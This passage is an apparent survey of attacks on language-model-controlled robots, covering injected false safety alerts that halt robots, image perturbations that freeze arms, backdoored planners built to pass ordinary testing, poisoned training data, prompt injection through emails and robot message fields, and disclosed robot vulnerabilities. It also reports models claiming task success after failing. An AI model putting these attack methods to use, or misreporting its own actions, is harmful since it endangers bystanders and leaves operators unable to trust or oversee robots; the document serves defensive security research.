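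Of the 44 cautious sentences in the model's logs while it was acting, 42 concerned the robot's own movement, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. Possible harm to anyone came up in only 3 of 464 calls to the model. Grover suggests that the control loop is responsible, because it prompts the model only for the next movement towards the user's goal and lets it opt out only when the goal can't be achieved. Grover didn't test other loops, so this is a guess. Sun, Leet and colleagues used the same control software, so part of the gap in both studies may come from that software and might shrink with a different prompt.

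A model's report of its own actions can be wrong too. *From Language to Action* (2026) compares such reports with the state of a simulated world. Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial, but all the other models sometimes reported success after failing, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time. An operator who relies on these reports may not learn that anything went wrong.

If a VLA produces no readable plan, a monitor may have no words to compare with the movement. Liu and colleagues warn that even when a model gives a harmless explanation, the coordinates, speed or grasp target may already be wrong. They want future VLAs to output something an outside monitor can check, such as their uncertainty or an estimate of the safety cost. Without such outputs, a monitor mostly has to check the movements themselves. Ma and colleagues also describe research in which text with no coherent meaning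 disturbed a VLA's movements. A filter that looks for harmful meaning would find nothing in such text.

### Harmless rewording

Some robots go wrong when an instruction is reworded, even if nobody intended an attack. In *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (2024), Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues at the University of Maryland slightly changed the instructions and images given to two robot systems. Task success fell by 22.2% in one and 14.6% in the other. Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot that behaves differently when asked to "grab" a red ball than when asked to pick it up. They note that language models handle rewording well in text-only uses, and suspect that the step from text to action introduces the weakness.

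Later evidence casts some doubt on that explanation. Li, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 watch recordings of robots and score them against reworded versions of the same instruction. Its rating of the same recording switched between success and failure in 15.3% of 613 cases when the rewording changed vocabulary, and in 30.0% of 834 cases when it changed how the instruction framed the action and its goal. GPT-5.1 scored the recordings without controlling a robot, so its sensitivity to wording can't have come from turning language into action. Models trained specifically to score robots were much more consistent.

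The Maryland figures describe old systems and combine changes to wording with changes to images. The later test measures a judge, not a controller. Neither gives a good estimate of how often rewording misleads a current robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues used only one wording for each task, so their refusal rates might also change if the tasks were reworded.

### Harmful plans that a robot cannot carry out

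Researchers have led both commercial and research robots into unsafe actions through language alone, as Li, Luo and colleagues recount. But a harmful plan is only dangerous if the robot can carry it out. The object may be out of reach, the robot may lack the skill, a collision limit may stop the arm, or an earlier step may have failed. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers overestimate physical risk when they count every failure to refuse as a successful attack. They recommend measuring two stages:

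plan-level attack success rate = trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal ÷ all trials

execution-level attack success rate = trials in which the final physical state meets the attacker's goal ÷ all trials

transfer ratio = execution-level rate ÷ plan-level rate

Suppose an attack is tested in 100 trials and produces a harmful plan in 80 and a harmful physical result in 24. The plan-level rate is 0.80, the execution-level rate is 0.24, and the transfer ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 0.30. If all 24 physical results came from harmful plans, the other 56 harmful plans caused no physical harm.

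Whether the protection lasts depends on why those 56 plans failed. The protection should last if a speed limit or a protective stop blocked them, but if the gripper kept dropping things, it will disappear when somebody fits a better gripper. The ratio doesn't separate these causes, and it doesn't cover harmless plans that end in accidents.

Few studies report both stages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, measured them on the same tasks, using three simulated platforms. Their attacker left the user's instruction alone and gave the planner false text about the scene, such as a wrong property or location for an object. A typical goal was to make the robot pick up a tomato instead of bread, so the rates measure control over the result, not injury. These are averages over the three platforms, with transfer ratios calculated from them:

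| Planner | Plan-level rate | Execution-level rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% | 0.49 |

GPT-5.6-luna was no safer than the other two models in the simulated world, although its plans made it look much the safest. It adopted the attacker's goal less often, but the robot could carry out a larger share of the plans that did adopt it. Plan-level rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order. With DeepSeek on one platform, one attack succeeded more often than another at the plan level (75% to 66%) but less often at the execution level (21% to 32%).

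These transfer ratios are probably higher than they would be for harmful plans in general, because Liu, Wang and colleagues included only goals the simulated robot could achieve and counted only tasks it completed when nobody was attacking. On one platform DeepSeek completed just 25% of its tasks without an attack, so its result there is based on a small sample. The researchers also ran a demonstration on a real humanoid robot, which left its route and walked towards a computer. They typed in the scene description because the robot didn't send camera images to the planner, and they gave no success rate.

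*AGENTSAFE* (2026) criticizes most safety benchmarks for measuring mainly final outcomes, which hides where a failure began. Its tests score perception, planning and execution separately. If a study reports only one of these stages, a robot's builder has to guess about the other two.

Tests on robot arms suggest that clumsiness is a temporary defence. In Grover's tests, the arm completed the harmful action in 4 of 15 attempts (27%). In the other 11, the model gave up because it had trouble handling the object, never because of the danger. Grover also cites an earlier test, with different hardware and tasks, in which the same model carried out 60% of 100 harmful instructions.

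In Sun and Zhang's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra reached the unsafe outcome in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. The model never refused, so the remaining trials were all failed attempts. Some of the unsafe outcomes were changes to a settings file, which Sun and Zhang counted as soon as the agent saved them, so the figures mix digital results with physical ones. Still, if a robot is safe only because it fails at harmful tasks, improving its abilities makes it more dangerous.

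### Harm that nobody can undo

Ma and colleagues write that robot failures, unlike those of AI without a body, have irreversible physical consequences, and they describe digital outputs such as text and recommendations as reversible. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose user can ignore a bad answer, but less so for software agents that spend money, delete files and send messages.

A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, though perhaps not after the recipient has withdrawn the money. A deleted file is recoverable only if there is a copy the agent couldn't reach. A leaked secret is worse, because although a company can change a stolen password, it can't make strangers forget a customer's medical history. Many robot errors, by contrast, are trivial to reverse. Someone can carry the bin back to the right table, or put down the tomato and pick up the bread.

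Irreversible harm is therefore not unique to robots, and digital harm can spread further, since a leaked file can reach people anywhere while a robot arm can hit only those within reach. The better argument for treating robots differently is that no precaution taken in advance can make a bodily injury reversible. A company can guard against a software agent's mistakes by keeping backups, delaying large payments or holding outgoing email for a few minutes.

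Researchers face the same limitation in their own experiments. They can run a software agent on a disposable copy of a computer and restore the copy afterwards. *BadWAM* (2026), however, reports attacks on robot models that predict how a scene will change as they act, and it tests them only in simulation because the consequences on a real robot could not be limited in advance. Li, Luo and colleagues mention another team that stopped its tests on a real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. Much of the evidence about physical harm therefore comes from simulators, which makes the size of the danger harder to judge.

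A reversible change can still do lasting damage if nobody notices it. In one of Sun and Zhang's tasks, a false statement in an email led the agent to cut the permitted rotation of a robot's joint from 320 degrees to 40. The setting would be easy to restore, but until someone did so, the arm's reach would be restricted in every job.

In another of their tasks, a physical action causes harm on a computer. An email asks the agent to have the arm press a key on a keyboard while the screen shows a permission prompt for installing malicious software. Agent programs normally ask the user before taking such a step in software, but here the robot grants permission by pressing the key. A robot arm can thus give an attacker a new way to cause the kinds of digital harm that software agents already cause, including irreversible ones.

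## Attacks that make a robot stop

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user usually loses a little time. An office assistant that halts halfway through an inbox leaves the remaining emails unchanged. A robot that halts may be in the path of a vehicle or holding a load in the air.

In January 2026 a Coco Robotics delivery robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami, and about 15 minutes later a train destroyed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). The collision reportedly injured nobody, and the company blamed a hardware failure, not an attack. Congressman Patronis (2026) wrote in a letter to the US transport safety board that a similar collision could be far more severe. Stopping can also be dangerous when a robot arm is holding a heavy bin above someone's head, or when a hospital robot has lifted a patient halfway out of bed.

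Security engineers call a system's ability to work when someone needs it "availability". When a software agent stops working, the result is often a business problem, although an agent that runs a hospital's records system is an exception. When a robot stops working, people can get hurt if it stops in a dangerous place or at a dangerous moment, or if its unfinished job was protecting someone. In those cases an attacker can do harm by making the model cautious enough to stop the robot, without getting it to accept a dangerous order.

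### False alerts in the audio channel

Semantic denial of service means stopping a system by giving it a believable reason to stop, instead of breaking it or flooding it with traffic. The problem is older than LLM-controlled robots. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) reports nine such weaknesses in three planning programs from open-source driving systems, none of which used a language model. Seven of the weaknesses could make a car stop permanently, in some cases because of cardboard boxes or parked bicycles that were entirely off the road. When a language model controls the robot, an attacker can give the reason in ordinary words.

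*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this kind of attack on four vision-language models in a simulated home robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, its current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone's audio. It then chose one of 25 actions. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model and could only add a short false safety alert to the transcript. An attacker could deliver such an alert to one robot through a hidden loudspeaker, or to a whole fleet through a compromised transcription service.

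With the five most effective alerts and no defence, Gemini-3-Flash chose to stop in 71.0% of trials, GPT-5-Nano in 70.4%, InternVL3.5-38B in 45.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 84.0%. Without an alert, undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials.

The full set of 15 alerts included orders to stop and reports of a hazard. Averaged over all models and defences, the orders caused stops in 8% to 34% of trials and the hazard reports in 2% to 11%. The most effective hazard report concerned a fault inside a motor, which a camera can't confirm or rule out. Steinberg and Gal conclude that models partly check alerts against the camera image. That can't fully explain the results, because a gas leak is also invisible, and reports of one caused stops in only 3.8% of trials.

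The researchers also compared three ways of routing speech to the model:

- The operator's speech and all other speech in the room shared one transcript. Hard stops ranged from 6.7% to 12.2%, depending on the model.
- An earlier program labelled each speaker as verified or unknown. This cut InternVL's rate from 11.8% to 4.9%, but Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often than before.
- The operator typed instructions, and the transcript held only speech from the room. Every model's rate fell, to between 2.2% and 3.9%.

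Typed instructions therefore look like the best of the three arrangements, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the false alert stayed in the transcript or appeared in the typed message. If it was in the typed message, the lower rates may show only that models give more weight to alerts from a microphone.

Repeating an alert did little for the attacker, whereas adding a different one often helped a good deal. These are the rates of hard stops for a set of six effective alerts:

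| Alerts in the transcript | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Two different ones | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

According to the paper's summary, two different alerts are two to four times as effective as one repeated alert, but these figures give ratios of about 1.0 to 2.0. Steinberg and Gal suggest that models treat different alerts as independent evidence of one emergency. Safety engineers treat readings from separate sensors the same way. But a transcript doesn't show that both alerts came from one loudspeaker.

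Safety training may not be the main reason these attacks work. A version of Qwen with its safety training removed stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. The researchers attribute the weakness to instruction-following in general, though they tested this on only one model.

### What the defences cost

Steinberg and Gal tested seven sets of standing instructions, including an undefended baseline. Besides hard stops, they counted "disruption", which includes calling a human or merely acknowledging the alert instead of continuing the task. The table uses the five most effective alerts. Qwen has its own column because it behaved so differently from the other models.

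| Instruction to the model | Hard stops, average of four models | Disruption, average without Qwen | Disruption, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 67.6% | 64.1% | 96% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 59.3% | 100% |
| Check the alert against the camera | 30.6% | 37.6% | 86% |
| Slow down and ask, but don't stop | 24.2% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 23.1% | 100% |
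| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 21.9% | 98% |
| Wait for three consistent alerts | 9.1% | 25.5% | 87% |

The instruction about registered voices was always likely to fail, because a model can't recognise a voice from a transcript. Checking the camera raised InternVL's hard stops from 45% to 71%.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but don't prevent it. Qwen's results fit this conclusion. When told to distrust audio, it mostly stopped halting and began acknowledging alerts instead. But Qwen often did this without an attack, and after subtracting that baseline, Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 of the 98 percentage points of disruption to the false alert. On Gemini, the same instruction cut disruption from 77% to 5%. The instruction worked less well in four-turn conversations, where 31% to 79% of the attacked turns were still disrupted, depending on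 the model. Some responses counted as disruption are also sensible or minor. Calling a person is a reasonable response to a reported gas leak, and a robot that acknowledges one alert and then carries on loses only one step.

When instructed to distrust audio, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard alerts, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. Waiting for three alerts before responding could also miss real hazards, since someone with a hand caught in the machinery may manage only one shout. The researchers found no instruction that kept the robot both available and responsive to danger. A robot that has to heed genuine signs faces the same difficulty.

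The experiment tested only the model's decisions, with no physical robot and no sound played in a room. The only defences tested were written into the prompt. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the model, such as voice identification before transcription or a separate hazard detector, but didn't test any.

### False stops and missed hazards

An invented example shows why better wording can't remove this trade-off. Suppose a warehouse's robots hear 10 warnings of real hazards a year and 200 false ones, from jokes, misheard speech and the occasional prankster. If a false warning produces the same transcript as a real one, and the model has nothing else to go on, it must stop equally often for both. Let s be the share of warnings for which the robots stop, F the number of false warnings and H the number of real ones:

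false stops = s × F

missed hazards = (1 − s) × H

Suppose also that every missed hazard causes an accident, and that one in 100 false stops does too, because the robot halts on a ramp or in front of a forklift. To keep the calculation simple, assume that stopping for a real hazard carries no risk.

| Robots stop for | False warnings a year | False stops | Accidents from false stops | Missed hazards | Total accidents |
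|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of warnings | 200 | 180 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 10% of warnings | 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 90% of warnings | 2,000 | 1,800 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 10% of warnings | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

In an ordinary year the cautious robots are much safer, but if an attacker raises the number of false warnings to 2,000, the robots that ignore most warnings have fewer accidents. The two policies lead to the same number of accidents at 1,000 false warnings, where 1% of F equals H. An attacker who can trigger enough false warnings can therefore give the owner a good reason to make the robots respond less to real danger. Operators may also respond less informally, since, as Steinberg and Gal point out, people who receive many false alerts learn to ignore them.

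The robots need evidence that distinguishes real warnings from false ones. If a separate sensor let them stop for 90% of real hazards but only 10% of false warnings, the total would be 1.2 accidents in an ordinary year and 3 in a year under attack. This works only for hazards the sensor can detect, and only while the attacker can't also fool the sensor.

### Images that freeze a robot

A robot can also stop for no reason that a person would recognise. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the camera images given to three VLAs. These models output movements as a series of codes, one of which means no movement. The altered images made that code the most likely output, whatever the user had asked for.

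The attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, for an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. Images computed for a single instruction worked much less often on other instructions (3% to 20%), so the researchers computed each image against 20 instructions.

The attacker needed the model's weights and direct control of the digital image, and all the tests used simulated tasks. The changes, like Chang and colleagues' faint noise, might not survive image compression. But a printed patch can have a similar effect on a real arm. In the *Hidden in Plain Sight* test, the arm took the attacker's chosen action and then stayed still.

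Freezing the arm also keeps the camera's view the same, whereas an attack that makes the arm move wrongly may change the view and spoil the effect of the altered image. A frozen arm may also look like it has finished its job or is waiting for the next one, so Wang, Li and colleagues warn that monitors and people could be slow to notice.

| | Semantic denial of service | Action freezing |
|---|---|---|
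| Entry point | Microphone or its transcript | Camera image |
| What the attacker needs | A way to get words into the transcript | In *FreezeVLA*, the model's weights and control of the image |
| Why the robot stops | The model understands a false alert and acts on it | The altered image makes "no movement" the likeliest output |
| Trace left behind | Often an explanation that mentions the alert | Little to distinguish it from normal waiting |
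| What a defence must do | Establish whether the warning is true | Keep the model's vision accurate |

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) distinguishes attacks that keep a robot from acting from those that slow a model's computation, although a robot that acts too late can also collide or drop its load. Attackers can also stop a robot by poisoning its training data. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a trigger word sends an arm to one fixed position.

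Liu and colleagues discuss both semantic denial of service and action freezing under "execution control and availability". But their own rule is to record where an attack first enters, so the microphone and the camera would be better labels. Both attacks use existing entry points and make them more dangerous, because even an output that looks cautious can now cause physical harm.

### Safe states and degraded modes

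Robot engineers already plan for stops by designing safe states and degraded modes. A machine in a safe state can wait without undue risk, for example with its load lowered and its brakes on. A degraded mode lets it continue with reduced abilities, perhaps at walking pace. The warehouse robot could set down its bin and roll into a marked bay before halting. These measures make a single stop much less dangerous, whether it results from an attack, a software fault or a failing battery.

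A safe state helps less when an attacker can trigger it again and again. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, tested the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. Its software halts everything if a command would move an arm too fast or out of bounds. An attacker on the network could trigger that halt with a single message and keep the robot from restarting properly by repeating the message. The protection worked as designed, but the repeated halts would have made surgery impossible.

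Bonaci and colleagues recommend encrypting and authenticating the messages between surgeon and robot. In their tests, encryption used about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory and did not noticeably raise processor load. This remedy suits a robot with one surgeon better than a robot that responds to spoken warnings, because the person who sees a child behind the robot may be a stranger whose voice nobody has registered.

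A safe state chosen in advance can also be wrong for the machine's location. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu lost contact with their cloud service in Wuhan. This triggered a "minimum risk" strategy that stopped about 80 to 100 cars where they were, some of them on main roads, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Several vehicles rear-ended the stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Nobody had attacked the cars, but an attacker who cut the same connection could presumably have stopped them too.

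Human help, a common fallback, also has limits. Passengers in the Wuhan cars got no effective help through the emergency button or screen phone, and traffic police had to free them. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a Waymo car got stuck beside traffic cones and called remote operators twice, but their help made matters worse.

Adding automatic checks can cause more needless stops. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers who test such checks to report how often the checks intervene and how many ordinary tasks the robot still completes, along with any gain in safety. Emergency stops remain an important defence, but a robot that stops for everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only dangerous movements.

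A mandatory Chinese standard, in final draft since June 2026, would require self-driving systems to choose a reasonable response locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That addresses what went wrong in Wuhan, but it would not help if a car's connection is working and its microphone picks up a convincing false warning.

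## Suppliers, robot software, networks and other robots

The robotaxis in Wuhan stopped because they lost contact with a cloud service. The imaginary warehouse robot depends just as heavily on things that its owner didn't make and can't fully inspect. Its planner was trained on data sold by other companies, its programs exchange messages through free software, its plans come from a rented model, and some of its information about the building comes from other robots.

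Many of these risks are old. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* that conventional robots already had insecure communication channels, and that robots built on large models inherit them. A language model used as an office assistant also depends on suppliers and a cloud provider. A risk counts as evidence of a larger attack surface only if combining a language model with a robot makes it worse.

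### How a backdoor survives testing

An owner normally tests a planner by giving it ordinary jobs and checking the plans. A backdoor survives because the attacker trained the model to pass exactly this kind of test. In simplified form, the training minimises

total error = error on ordinary commands + distance from the attacker's plan on commands with the trigger

An honest trainer would minimise only the first term. Adding the second need not make the ordinary plans worse. The tester would have to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is a pair of word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a million random tries would have about a 0.04% chance of including the right one.

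Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted backdoors of this kind in planners for household robots (*MuTRAP*, 2025, accepted for the 2026 edition of IROS, a large robotics conference). In their set-up, many robots share one central language model, which the attacker never alters. Each robot adds a "soft prompt", a small set of learned numbers that adapts the central model to that robot's work. The attacker either supplies the examples for tuning the soft prompt or runs the tuning service. To activate the backdoor, somebody must later get a trigger word into a command.

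The researchers tried this on seven open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. With a trigger in the command, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. The rate measures plans and gives partial credit, so a plan with two of the attacker's three steps scores two-thirds. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans had none of the harmful steps.

They also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator. Average success was between 37.4% and 68.8% for the clean versions and between 44.5% and 70.7% for the versions with a backdoor, which did slightly better in all five cases. Success on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. One model's success at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while its success at using a computer rose from 53.1% to 68.7%. A tester might notice the drop on the cat task but would have little reason to suspect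 sabotage.

If an attacker plants several triggers in a model, the model may start to treat any odd word as a trigger. With 10 triggers chosen by an older method, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in 71.6% of trials. Al Nahian and colleagues cut this to 2.5% with their method, and to 1.6% with 20 triggers. They present the low rates as evidence of stealth, but even these rates could help a tester find the backdoor. If the tests are independent, a tester who added random words to 100 ordinary commands would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan at the 2.5% rate, and about an 80% chance at the 1.6% rate. These rates come from the smallest of the seven models, and unrelated words might set off a backdoor with a single trigger less often.

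The experiments covered only household tasks and no commercial models. The researchers also demonstrated a harmful plan on a real robot arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand, but gave no success rate. Gong and colleagues point out that attacks of this type usually require control over the training process, which limits them to suppliers, insiders and people who have broken into a supplier's systems.

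A software agent has the same weakness, though an attack on it has different consequences from an attack on a robot. If a contractor fine-tuned the office assistant on poisoned examples, a trigger in an email could make it forward confidential files, and normal testing would miss the trigger too.

### A second model to check each plan

Some of the same researchers built a checker. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a second language model as a judge, which examines a plan before the robot carries it out:

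1. The software removes from the scene description every object that the plan doesn't involve.
2. The judge receives the next action, the state of the remaining objects and the actions so far, and labels the action harmful or harmless.
3. If the action is harmless, another call to the model updates the state of the objects.
4. The process repeats until the plan ends or the judge finds a harmful action, which stops the robot.

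Updating the state matters when no single step looks dangerous. For example, a robot may pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated chores and then serve coffee in the same cup. The judge can detect the harm in the last step only if it still has a record of the bleach.

To test *PROTEA*, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour from 91 examples they had written. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five ordinary steps in the hard cases. The researchers compared *PROTEA* with a plain method, in which the judge receives the whole plan and scene at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

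| Judge | Recall, plain method | Recall, *PROTEA* | Precision, plain method | Precision, *PROTEA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, the step-by-step check caught no more harmful plans and raised more false alarms. They saw one action at a time and flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin. The check substantially raised recall, even on the hard cases, for three other models that had missed many more harmful plans with the plain method. With that method, Llama 3.3 70B had caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model acting as judge.

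False alarms would be a bigger problem in a workplace than in the test, because harmful plans would be much rarer. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 95% of harmful plans but wrongly stops 7% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it would raise about one correct alarm and 70 false ones, and every false alarm would halt a robot in the middle of a job.

*PROTEA* also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and the world state is accurate. Trusting the judge may be reasonable against the *MuTRAP* attack, which leaves the central model clean, because the same model could act as the judge without the poisoned soft prompt. But if an attacker has altered the world state, as in the maintenance cage example, the false record would mislead both the planner and the judge.

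### Training data that looks safe

Chatbot developers can collect training text from the web, but a person usually has to steer a robot through each example of a physical task. Robot developers therefore buy recordings of these examples from specialist suppliers. Some also use a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, to generate new examples from a few real ones.

Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) studied a dishonest supplier who makes faint changes to recordings sold for training robots, in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a robot trained on them directly would behave safely. But when the buyer feeds them to a world model to generate more training examples, those examples may show a robot doing something dangerous. A buyer who inspects the purchased data finds nothing wrong, because the dangerous behaviour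 first appears in the examples that the buyer's own software generates.

The researchers tested this with nine dangerous objects in three simulated scenes. The attack worked best when the camera angle was slightly unfamiliar to the world model and the developer's task description was vague. Under those conditions, the generated video showed the dangerous action in about 42% of trials, averaged over the nine objects. The average was about 4% with a familiar angle and a specific description, and about 1% or less without an attack. The developer can write specific descriptions, but the supplier chooses the camera angle.

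Nobody has yet shown this attack working from start to finish on a real robot. The generated videos contained mistakes, such as objects appearing from nowhere, and the researchers judged them too poor to train a VLA without much more engineering. They did complete the attack in a simple simulated navigation task, using a different kind of world model and corrupting 5% of the starting scenes. The resulting program behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The attacker needed full access to the world model, which is plausible because training one is so expensive that many developers use the same public models.

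Buyers can inspect both the generated and the purchased examples, but Rathbun and colleagues found existing filters unreliable or useless for this. Developers of software agents also train on other models' output, so they share this weakness, but it is worse for robots because their developers have fewer alternatives to buying data.

### Robot messages that a planner can read

The ROS 2 middleware divides a robot's software into small programs that exchange messages on named topics. One program publishes the battery level, another publishes camera images, and any program that needs the information subscribes to the topic. A publisher works the same way regardless of which programs subscribe, so an engineer can add a language-model planner to a robot by subscribing it to existing topics.

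The messages usually travel through DDS, a standard for sharing data between programs on a network. ROS 2 can encrypt them and check who sent them, but the robot's builder must turn these protections on. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports a flaw in the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. On one version of its software, someone on the same network could use unauthenticated DDS messages to run programs with full control of the machine. The protective software can also be an entry point. Gong and colleagues cite an attack that used a tampered copy of SROS2, the package that adds security to ROS 2.

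False messages are an inherited risk, but like false sensor readings, their effects can spread further through a planner. If an attacker falsely tells a hospital's delivery robots that the lift is broken, an older robot waits or takes the ramp until a correct report arrives. A planner may store in its memory that the lift is unreliable and avoid it for days.

Many robot messages also have a text field where a program can describe a fault for human engineers. Older controllers ignore this field, but a language-model planner that receives the whole message may treat the text as an instruction. The field then becomes an entry point for prompt injection, even though no one has changed the middleware.

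An attacker with full access to the middleware can usually command the motors directly, as Dorzhiev noted, and gains mainly concealment by going through the planner. The planner is more useful to an attacker who controls only one minor device, such as the lift or a door sensor. That attacker could previously cause only one kind of trouble, but might now influence any job the planner handles.

### Cloud links and updates

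Cloud services carry a similar mix of old and new risks. A compromised service has always been able to send a robot the wrong way by giving it a false map. Gong and colleagues note that it can now also change what the model is told, a risk that the office assistant shares.

Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, recommends that robot makers sign their updates, release them in stages and keep a way to return to the previous version. These measures suit software on the robot, but the provider of a rented model can replace the model without sending the robot anything, a risk that owners may overlook. *When Prompts Control Robots* reports substituting another model in a published robot system because OpenAI had withdrawn the one the system was designed for. After a similar substitution, an owner's existing safety tests would describe a planner the robot no longer uses.

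A signature also proves only who released an update. If the maker unknowingly tuned its planner on poisoned data, the update would contain a backdoor and still have a valid signature.

### A humanoid and a missing ownership check

In August 2026, the researcher who had examined the Go2 disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot also made by Unitree. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one attack started from the robot's local network and the other from within Bluetooth range. Both relied on ordinary programming mistakes, not on misleading a language model.

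The Bluetooth route also depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. The robot accepted a first contact from any nearby device, but the later steps required a secret key specific to that robot. The cloud service gave the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account because it didn't check whether they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could go on to control the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. The compromised robot could then pass the attack to another robot in range, though the researcher tested this on only two robots in one room.

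Unitree added the missing check in July 2026, before the disclosure, and this stopped the attack as the researcher had demonstrated it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that should block the rest of the attack route, although the researcher had not verified the fix. The company also paid $6,700 in rewards for the reports.

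Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had a similar fault. Each vacuum had a digital certificate that identified it to the cloud, but the certificate also let it send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. A researcher who owned two vacuums used the certificate from one to control the other and to view the camera on models that had one. The maker corrected the permissions in July 2026. One version of the control software for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in. Spain's cyber security agency listed no fix for this flaw.

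These are inherited risks, and a planner adds little for an attacker who already controls the whole machine. But they affect the comparison with software agents, because flaws in robots seem harder to fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. An attacker could exploit 65.5% of its 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. The database had confirmed evidence of a fix for 49.8% of the robot flaws, compared with 90% of those in AI software, though some of the other robot flaws may have undocumented fixes.

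Governments have begun to treat suppliers as a risk. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to a list of restricted equipment, so new models will in principle be unable to obtain authorisation for sale. Unitree says its main existing products remain authorised. The rule therefore does not remove robots like the G1, and it would not have prevented the faults in the Shark vacuums or the Vision 60, which come from American companies.

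### One poisoned prompt, several robots

Robots that work together often share a planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* simulated one to three robots working in a kitchen, controlled by a system that used GPT-4o-mini. At each step, the model received every robot's observations in a single call and returned an action for each robot. The attacker could add text to the task instruction or to a robot's observations. The attacker's goal was either to break two objects or to cause a dangerous four-step sequence with a knife and a microwave oven.

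The researchers began with one robot, which carried out all or part of the attacker's goal in 54 of 80 attacked runs (67.5%). In 10 of those 54 it also finished its own job, so an owner who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the attack. In another 20 runs the robot achieved neither the attacker's goal nor its own.

Attacks through the robot's observations were less successful when the goal had more steps. With the three kinds of attack text that the researchers tried on both goals, the robot completed 63% of the steps in the two-step goal and 15% in the four-step one. When the same texts were in the task instruction, it completed 57% and 45%. The researchers explain that one part of the system breaks the instruction into smaller tasks, which helps the robot carry out a longer attack, while text from the scene mostly bypasses that part. Their later tests found harmful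 entries in the list of smaller tasks even when the attack text came from the scene, so such text can still affect that part.

In the tests with several robots, only one robot's observations contained the attack text. The attack was meant to break the two objects.

| Robots | Attack text in the observations of | Clean robots that did something harmful | Team finished its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
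| Two | The first robot | The second, in 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| Two | The second robot | None | 0 of 5 runs |
| Three | The first robot | The second in 3 of 5 runs, the third in 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 runs |
| Three | The third robot | None | 4 of 5 runs |

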